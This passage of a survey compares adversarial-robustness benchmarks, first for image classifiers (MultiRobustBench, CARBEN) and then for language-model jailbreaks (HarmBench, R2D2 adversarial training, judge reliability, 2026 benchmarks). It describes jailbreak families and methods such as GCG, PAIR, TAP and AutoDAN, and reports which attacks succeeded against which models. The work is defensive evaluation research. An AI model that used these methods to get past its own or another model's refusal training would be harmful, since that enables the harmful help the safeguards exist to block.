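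In Tramèr and Boneh's CIFAR-10 experiments, the ℓ∞-trained network had 16.4% accuracy under ℓ1 attacks and the ℓ1-trained network had 66.2%, so the ℓ∞-trained network has a worst-case ratio of 25. The ratio is 75 for the ℓ1-trained network and 93 for the better jointly trained network. A defence trained on both attack types can therefore come close to the networks trained on each type alone, at least at one fixed attack strength.

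Kang and colleagues also divide by the accuracy of specialised networks, but they add up the accuracies first. Suppose a specialised network has 80% accuracy at a low attack strength and 20% at a high one, and a defence has 72% and 2%. Kang's score is 100 · (72 + 2)/(80 + 20) = 74. The two competitiveness ratios are 90 and 10, which average 50. Averaging the ratios gives the hard attack as much weight as the easy one, so a failure at high strength lowers the score far more.

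The ratio is only as reliable as the specialised network. In Maini and colleagues' results, the ℓ1-trained network had 7.9% accuracy under ℓ1 attacks. If we used it as the reference, the MSD network, with 53.0% accuracy, would get a ratio of 671. A defence that uses a large network can also score above 100 because the reference networks in MultiRobustBench are small.

The benchmark's other metric, the stability constant, measures how sharply a defence's accuracy changes between attacks of similar difficulty. An attack's difficulty is the error rate of its specialised network. For each attack used to train the defence, we find other attacks within three percentage points of its difficulty and divide the difference in accuracy by the difference in difficulty. The stability constant is the largest of these ratios, so lower is better.

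When two attacks are almost equally difficult, the calculation involves dividing by a number close to zero, which helps explain why the published constants range from 1.75 to 5,823. The lowest is for a defence trained on no attacks, so clean images could be compared only with very weak attacks. Dai and colleagues therefore advise comparing only defences trained on the same attacks. Among four models trained against ℓ2 changes, the constant was 458 for one that used extra synthetic images and 1,110 for one with ordinary PGD training.

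### Results on sixteen models

Different models lead the two rankings:

| Ranking | Training | Clean accuracy | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average, 1st | ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞, with extra images | 88.87% | 67.76 |
| Average, 2nd | ℓ2, with a million synthetic images | 91.79% | 65.44 |
| Average, 3rd | ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ | 81.45% | 63.54 |
| Worst case, 1st | LPIPS, with a penalty on varying outputs | 72.47% | 3.30 |
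| Worst case, 2nd | LPIPS | 71.58% | 3.04 |
| Worst case, 3rd | Random changes only | 72.14% | 2.47 |

The network with the second-best average was trained on only one norm. This agrees with Kang and colleagues' finding that ℓ2 training is a strong baseline against unseen perturbation types. The three models that perform best in the worst case rank fourth to sixth by average ratio and have the lowest clean accuracies of all 16 models.

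A worst-case ratio of 3.30 means that at least one of the 180 attacks left the model with no more than 3.3% accuracy, because the specialised network can't exceed 100%. Random guessing among ten classes gives 10% accuracy and so a ratio of at least 10, which means all 16 models did worse than guessing. This comparison makes the defences look worse than they are, because a strong enough attack can push almost any accurate classifier below 10% but can't lower the accuracy of random guesses. The result does show that each defence gives almost no protection against at least one attack that a specialised network can partly resist.

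Attacks that move pixels were the hardest. The best average ratio any model reached was 38.48 on elastic attacks and 50.35 on StAdv, and neither of those models was among the top three on the overall average. In presenting the benchmark, Dai and colleagues say that spatial attacks generally dominate the worst-case scores. The worst-case ranking therefore largely measures resistance to warped images, even though it covers nine attack types.

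Dai and colleagues also trained their own networks to see which choices helped. For networks trained on LPIPS attacks, longer training raised the average ratio but lowered the worst-case ratio. Elastic attacks caused the drop, while longer training generally raised the lowest ratio for the other types. Adding elastic attacks to training hardly changed this pattern. With ℓ∞ or ℓ2 training, the worst-case ratio fell during the first 50 epochs and then stayed roughly level. Part of that fall is unavoidable because an untrained network has chance accuracy, about 10%, under every attack.

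Choices that help against a single known norm didn't always help here. Smaller ResNets had better ratios than larger ones. A million synthetic training images raised the average ratio of an LPIPS-trained ResNet-18 to 69.14 but left its worst-case ratio about the same, and its lowest ratios on StAdv and ReColor fell considerably. These experiments used weaker norm attacks than the leaderboard did, and the paper warns that the two sets of scores are not directly comparable, even though it presents 69.14 as better than anything on the leaderboard.

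The leaderboard's own attacks may also be too weak for some models. To save time, it uses only two of AutoAttack's four attacks for the three norms, leaving out the gradient-free Square Attack, and runs ReColor and StAdv for only 20 optimization steps each. It has the same admission rules as RobustBench, which reduces the risk. But the ℓ∞-trained MNIST network above shows that a model can mask gradients for one norm and not for another, and a rule about the whole model could miss this.

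### Several changes to the same image

MultiRobustBench applies one perturbation type at a time. Even the per-example worst case over types assumes that the attacker chooses a single type for each image. Tramèr and Boneh tested an attacker who divides the budget, using a fraction β of it for one type and 1 − β for the other. With β = 1/2, for instance, the attacker could rotate the image by up to 15° instead of 30° and then add ℓ∞ changes of half the usual size. These are accuracies of networks trained on both types:

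| Dataset and types | One type per image | Mixed types |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ℓ∞ and rotation or shift | 83.8% | 62.6% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ and rotation or shift | 65.7% | 56.0% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ and ℓ1 | 61.1% | 58.0% |

Mixing two norms helped the attacker much less than mixing a norm with a spatial change. The reason can be seen in a linear classifier. If the full ℓ∞ budget can lower its score by a and the full ℓ1 budget by b, a mixture that uses a fraction β of the first budget and 1 − β of the second lowers it by at most βa + (1 − β)b, which is never more than the larger of a and b. The harm from a spatial change doesn't scale in this way, because a small rotation may do nearly as much harm as a large one and leave most of the budget for other changes. A benchmark can therefore leave out mixtures of norms without becoming much weaker, but not mixtures of a norm and a spatial change.

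*CARBEN* (Hsiung, Tsai and colleagues, 2022) is a benchmark built around combinations of different perturbations. Its full attack applies six changes in sequence, each with its own limit: an ℓ∞ perturbation, a rotation, and changes to hue, saturation, brightness and contrast. The attack method, from *Towards Compositional Adversarial Robustness* (Hsiung, Tsai and colleagues, 2022), uses PGD to adjust each change and searches for the most harmful order.

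The order matters because the changes interact. Suppose one step adds 0.2 to a pixel value of 0.5 and another multiplies it by 1.5. Adding first gives 1.05, which is cut to the maximum of 1, while multiplying first gives 0.95. Six changes have 720 possible orders, so trying them all on every image would take far too long.

These are the three leading CIFAR-10 entries that Hsiung and colleagues published, where "semantic" means all the changes except the ℓ∞ perturbation:

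| Training | Clean | AutoAttack | Semantic | Full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Composite attacks | 85.37% | 41.92% | 70.33% | 21.70% |
| ℓ∞, with generated images | 85.64% | 56.85% | 22.21% | 6.56% |
| ℓ∞, with 100 million generated images | 88.74% | 66.10% | 17.37% | 4.88% |

The three networks rank in the opposite order under the full attack from their order under AutoAttack. Hsiung and colleagues also compared the rankings of RobustBench's top ten CIFAR-10 models. The rank correlation with AutoAttack was 0.16 for the semantic attack and 0.38 for the full one. With only ten models, a correlation has to exceed about 0.65 to be unlikely to arise by chance, so these figures are compatible with either no relation or a moderate one. The top ten models also tend to score similarly under AutoAttack, so small changes in score can reorder them. But the 48-point gap in semantic accuracy between the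 composite-trained network (70.33%) and the second entry (22.21%) is far too large to be explained by chance.

Dai and colleagues object that CARBEN's colour and rotation changes are weak because they apply one rule to the whole image. ReColor and StAdv can vary their changes by colour or by pixel, and they do more harm with less visible changes. CARBEN also tests each change at only one strength. The objection is fair for each change alone, but applying the five semantic changes in sequence lowered the accuracy of the most robust ℓ∞-trained network in the table from 88.74% to 17.37%, so the combination is not weak against networks that haven't trained on it. The composite-trained network's 70.33% is harder to interpret, because a network that resists whole-image changes may not resist ReColor or StAdv.

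### What the worst case over types depends on

A worst case over perturbation types depends on how strong the benchmark designer makes each type. Suppose two models have these accuracies:

| Model | Colour, strength 1 | Spatial, strength 1 | Spatial, strength 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 50% | 5% |
| B | 45% | 35% | 20% |

If the benchmark stops at strength 1, model A wins by 50% to 35%. If it includes the stronger spatial attack, model B wins by 20% to 5%. The competitiveness ratio can't prevent this reversal. If a specialised network has 40% accuracy under the stronger spatial attack, B still wins there, with a ratio of 50 to A's 12.5.

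MultiRobustBench tests a wide range of attack strengths. Its ℓ∞ budgets go up to 0.1 (about 25/255), three times the usual budget, which some critics of RobustBench already call unrealistically large. Its ℓ2 budgets go up to five times the usual 0.5. The worst-case ratio takes the minimum over all these strengths, so a model can rank low because of an attack that few people would consider a slight change.

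Kang and Dai both calibrate attacks by difficulty, which makes scores for different types comparable but doesn't make the attacks equally realistic. A warp and a colour shift that each halve a specialised network's accuracy may differ greatly in how visible they are and how easily an attacker could produce them. LPIPS comes closer to measuring visibility, although it relies on another neural network's responses. The MultiRobustBench site lets users choose which attack types to include when they compare models, but its official ranking always uses all nine.

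Attacks on a fixed list also stop being unseen once developers can download them. Kang and colleagues ask developers not to train on their six attacks, but this relies on trust. *Position* proposes testing how well a defence adapts when new attacks appear one after another. It notes that a fixed order could be unfair, because one defence may adapt to that order more easily than another defence does. It calls for a standard benchmark, which it says doesn't yet exist.

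The intended use can settle some of these choices. Kang and colleagues give the example of advertisers who alter the pixels of their ads to get past ad blockers. An advertiser controls the whole image and can combine any changes that leave the ad readable, so it is reasonable to test an ad blocker on the worst case for each example over many perturbation types and their mixtures. Hsiung and colleagues mention a filter on a camera lens, which shifts hue and saturation. Someone who can only attach such a filter can't bend the image, so elastic attacks, which determine most of the worst-case scores in MultiRobustBench, would reveal little about that threat.

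## Language models tested on several families of attack

People who attack a large language model (LLM) usually want harmful help that its developers trained it to refuse. Researchers call such an attack a jailbreak and report its attack success rate, the share of harmful requests for which the model gives a harmful answer. A lower rate means a more robust model. A benchmark of one attack per category is much harder to build for jailbreaks than for images, and the first difficulty is the threat model.

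### An attacker with no budget

Image attacks need a perturbation budget because the right answer depends on the image. If an attacker replaces a cat with a dog, the classifier should change its answer, and a small ε rules out such changes. Rando, Zhang and colleagues point out in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (2025) that jailbreaks have no similar limit, because a harmful answer is harmful whatever the input was. Researchers therefore almost always let the attacker write any text. Some also let the attacker retrain the model, which would make no sense for an image classifier because the attacker could train it to be wrong.

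Without ε, a limit on how much an attack may change an input, a proof of robustness has no bounded set of inputs to cover, and researchers have no common scale for comparing the strength of two attacks. They also have to decide case by case which inputs count as attacks. For example, getting a model to repeat a harmful text supplied in the prompt does not reveal a weakness, but researchers have no agreed rule for excluding such cases.

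Computation could replace ε as the attack budget. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2025) recommends comparing attacks at the same amount of computation or the same success rate, which most papers don't do. But computation is hard to compare across attacks. GCG, which uses gradients to search for a string of text, runs the model 256,000 times per request at its default settings. PAIR, in which a second LLM keeps rewriting the request, needs at most 60 answers from the target, but also up to 60 each from the second LLM and a judge.

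### Families that overlap

Most researchers sort jailbreaks by technique, such as role-play, persuasion or encoded text. *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025) sorts attempted jailbreaks into seven such families, with success rates from 9.4% to 17.2%. Attacks that relied on automatically optimized strings didn't fit any of the seven, so they went into a separate category, which had the highest success rate. A benchmark with one attack from each of the seven families would have left out the strongest kind.

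Even within one attack, the strongest version may not represent the others. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) varied the settings of PAIR and of an attack based on encoded text, and in both cases the best setting missed requests that other settings broke. The paper recommends also reporting union coverage, the share of requests broken by at least one setting. This is the per-example worst case within one family.

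### Success depends on a judge

Researchers can score an image attack by comparing the model's answer with the label, but for text they have to judge whether an answer is harmful, and they usually leave this to another LLM. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of jailbreaks, compared several automatic judges with human labels. Checking for typical refusal phrases matched the human labels 69.9% of the time, a GPT-4 judge 88.4%, and the paper's own trained judge 93.2%.

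The choice of judge can determine which attack looks strongest. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026), a change in the evaluation procedure moved one family of attacks from the top of the ranking to the bottom. Repeating unchanged requests seemed to succeed 100% of the time when the test checked only for refusal phrases, but 50% of the time when an LLM judged the responses. An informal manual review found a rate of 42%.

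Judges can also favour particular attacks or models. Beyer and colleagues had two popular judges score more than five million answers, and the success rates differed by up to 25% for some attacks and 24% for some models. Rando and colleagues add that a defence can get a nearly perfect score if it uses a filter similar to the judge, because the filter blocks the answers the judge would flag and lets through those the judge misses.

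When a judge can record false successes, accuracy under the per-example worst case is no longer an upper bound on true robust accuracy. If a judge wrongly marks 2% of harmless answers as successful attacks, and its mistakes are independent, then 30 attacks that all fail will still produce at least one recorded success on about 45% of requests. Adding attacks can therefore make the score less accurate, unless people check the successes by hand.

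Small test sets add uncertainty. Beyer and colleagues calculate that if an attack succeeds on 75 of 150 requests, the 95% confidence interval for its success rate runs from about 42% to 58%. Many published comparisons use 100 requests or fewer.

### No attack plays the part of PGD

PGD works on images because pixel values can change gradually and the loss measures something close to the error the attacker wants. Text changes one word or word fragment at a time, and no formula measures harmfulness. Automated attacks therefore optimize for a substitute, usually that the model begins its answer with a phrase that signals agreement, though it can still refuse in the next sentence.

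Rando and colleagues describe the resulting search as extremely inefficient and close to random. They say that human experts still find stronger attacks than automated methods do, so an automated attack's success rate against a model may be a poor estimate of the model's worst-case robustness.

Two sanity checks used for image models also don't work for language models. On images, white-box attacks should break nearly every undefended model, and an unlimited budget should bring accuracy to zero. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* notes that automated text attacks often fall well short of 100% success even on undefended models, although their budget is already unlimited. A low success rate could therefore mean either that the model is robust or that the attack is poor.

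Implementation affects the results as much as it did in AttackBench. Beyer and colleagues ran GCG against one Llama 3.1 model with several reasonable set-ups that differed in details such as chat format and numerical precision. The success rate ranged from 71% to 85%, but fell to 47% when they left out the system message, the standing instructions that precede a conversation.

Both Rando's group and *Adversarial Alignment* propose studying narrower problems with exact answers. For example, developers could train a model to reveal a secret key only when the input contains a hidden trigger. Researchers could then check success without a judge, and they would know in advance that a successful input exists, so a failed search would clearly be a failure of the attack. *Adversarial Alignment* discusses the objection that progress on such problems may not carry over to real attacks. People, not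 algorithms, found several simple rewordings that worked on most leading models, and a narrow test could have missed them.

### No attack or defence led throughout HarmBench

HarmBench compared 18 attack methods on 33 models and defences. It has 510 harmful requests, 400 of them text-only. Mazeika and colleagues found that every attack had a low success rate on at least one model, and every model did badly against at least one attack.

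Published results cover all 16 text methods on 19 open models. AutoDAN, which evolves human-written jailbreak templates, was strongest on nine of the models, GCG on eight, and two versions of TAP on one each. TAP is similar to PAIR but explores several rewrites at once. AutoDAN succeeded on 75.0% of requests with Zephyr 7B but on only 0.5% with Llama 2 7B, where GCG succeeded on 32.5%.

A benchmark using GCG alone would have understated one model's highest attack success rate by 55.3 points. Adding the transfer version of TAP, which reuses text developed against another model, would have reduced the largest error to 10.7 points. So a small set of attacks from different families can find most of the weakness found by all 16, at least when we score each model by its single worst attack. The published totals don't show which requests each attack succeeded on, so we can't calculate the per-example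 worst case.

### A model trained against GCG

Mazeika and colleagues also adapted adversarial training to LLMs. GCG took about 20 minutes to produce one attack on a model of this size, which was too slow to make new attacks for every batch. Their method, R2D2, keeps a pool of 180 attacked requests. In each round, it improves eight of them with five GCG steps, then updates the model. It occasionally replaces a fifth of the pool to keep the attacks varied.

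If x is an attacked request, t is the compliant opening that GCG tries to obtain and r is a fixed refusal, the training loss includes

−log(1 − p(t | x)) − log p(r | x)

The first term makes the compliant opening less likely, and the second makes the refusal more likely. A third term, computed on ordinary conversations, keeps the model useful.

The natural comparison is Zephyr 7B, which has the same base model but no training to avoid harmful answers. These are the success rates when we group the attacks by how they produce their text:

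| Family | Methods | Zephyr, average | R2D2, average | R2D2, range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimized strings, including GCG | 7 | 63.0% | 2.7% | 0.0–5.5% |
| Human-written templates, fixed or evolved | 2 | 70.5% | 15.3% | 13.6–17.0% |
| Text written by another LLM | 6 | 58.3% | 39.7% | 7.2–60.8% |

Robustness to GCG carried over almost completely to the other optimized strings and largely to the templates, but much less to attacks that use another LLM. PAIR's success rate fell only from 58.8% to 48.0%, and TAP's from 66.5% to 60.8%. R2D2 was the most robust of the 19 models against GCG but ranked 14th against TAP. The LLM-based attacks may also have been weaker than usual, because the researchers used a cheaper open model in place of the closed models that some of these attacks normally use.

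Beyer and colleagues attribute the pattern to the attacks' objectives. GCG and AutoDAN both optimize for a fixed compliant opening, which R2D2 learned to avoid, while PAIR relies on it much less. This is probably only part of the explanation. One of the LLM-based attacks also selects its text by how probable it makes a fixed opening, yet it succeeded 43.5% of the time. The fixed human templates, which don't optimize for any opening, succeeded only 13.6% of the time.

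Mazeika and colleagues suggest training on several different attacks. *Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks* (2025) reaches a similar view after training models on GCG alone. This training reduced the success of two other optimized-string attacks to nearly zero in most cases. When GCG was also the test attack, its success rate tended to rise with

√(length of the string in testing) / (length of the string in training)

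By this measure, doubling the length of the training strings offsets a fourfold increase in the length of the test strings. A model can thus resist a larger version of the attack it trained on, unlike Durgule's image network, whose accuracy collapsed when ε doubled. But the paper warns that training on a single attack may not generalize well to other kinds of attack.

### Average or worst attack

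HarmBench ranks models by their average success rate over all attacks. Ranking them by the most successful attack gives a different order:

| Model | Average success rate | Rank of 19 | Worst attack | Rank of 19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 10.4% | 3 | 37.5% | 3 |
| R2D2 | 18.9% | 4 | 60.8% | 6 |
| Qwen 7B | 34.0% | 6 | 59.2% | 4 |
| Koala 7B | 46.9% | 13 | 60.5% | 5 |

The three Llama 2 models take the first three places in both rankings. Below them, Koala 7B rises eight places and overtakes R2D2. R2D2's 28-point lead disappears, but the two models differ by only one request in 400 under their worst attacks, which is too little to call Koala more robust.

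The average still reflects differences between models that the worst attack doesn't. Given the harmful requests directly, with no attack, Koala complied with 38.3% of them and R2D2 with 14.2%. R2D2 is therefore the better choice for a developer worried about casual misuse, but the two models offer about the same protection against someone willing to try every attack.

The average also depends heavily on which attacks the benchmark includes. Seven of the 16 methods optimize strings, and R2D2 was trained against this family of attacks. Without those seven, R2D2's lead over Qwen 7B shrinks from 15 points to 3.

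### Results by family in 2026

The models in HarmBench are long out of date, but newer models show the same unevenness. *Jailbreak Foundry* (2026) ran 30 attacks on ten models with the same code and judge. On average, the attacks succeeded only 9.13% of the time against GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, and half of them never worked on it. But one attack succeeded 82% of the time and another 51.1%, and these two account for almost half of the successes against the model.

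GPT-3.5 Turbo, a much older model, had an average attack success rate of 78.8%, and several attacks succeeded on it every time. GPT-OSS-120B is ahead by either measure, but its lead shrinks from about 70 points to 18 when we compare worst attacks. A worst-case score can make a large improvement look much smaller, even when the models' ranking stays the same.

*AlcaTRAz* (2026) compares defences added to existing models, and scores how harmful the answers are instead of counting successful attacks. The paper's own defence lowered the median harm score under 21 of 23 attack conditions, in some cases from 9 to 2 or 3. Against an optimized-string attack, the median fell only from 10 to 8. The defence therefore looks strong on average, but would score poorly if judged by its worst result across attack families.

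No defence was best for every pairing of model and attack in this comparison. AlcaTRAz came first in 73.4% of pairings and RA-LLM in 23.5%. AlcaTRAz's developers calculated these shares using their own composite score, so the results need an independent check. The paper also warns that overall success rates depend on both the quality of a defence and the choice of attacks, as R2D2's shrinking lead over Qwen shows.

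*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) reports results both by type of attack and by type of harm. Role-play, templates and requests wrapped in a structured format were among the most effective attacks. The benchmark leaves out the results for one category, deceptive framing, because of a problem with the judge, so a worst-case score over its published categories can't detect a weakness to that kind of attack.

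Its results also show how an average can understate the harm an attacker could do. Models gave unsafe answers to requests about sexual content 20.31% of the time without any attack but only 17.67% of the time under attack. Many of the attacks must have made these requests less likely to succeed, but a real attacker would have sent the original request instead. A benchmark can avoid this problem by including the unmodified request among its attacks and scoring each request by its worst result.
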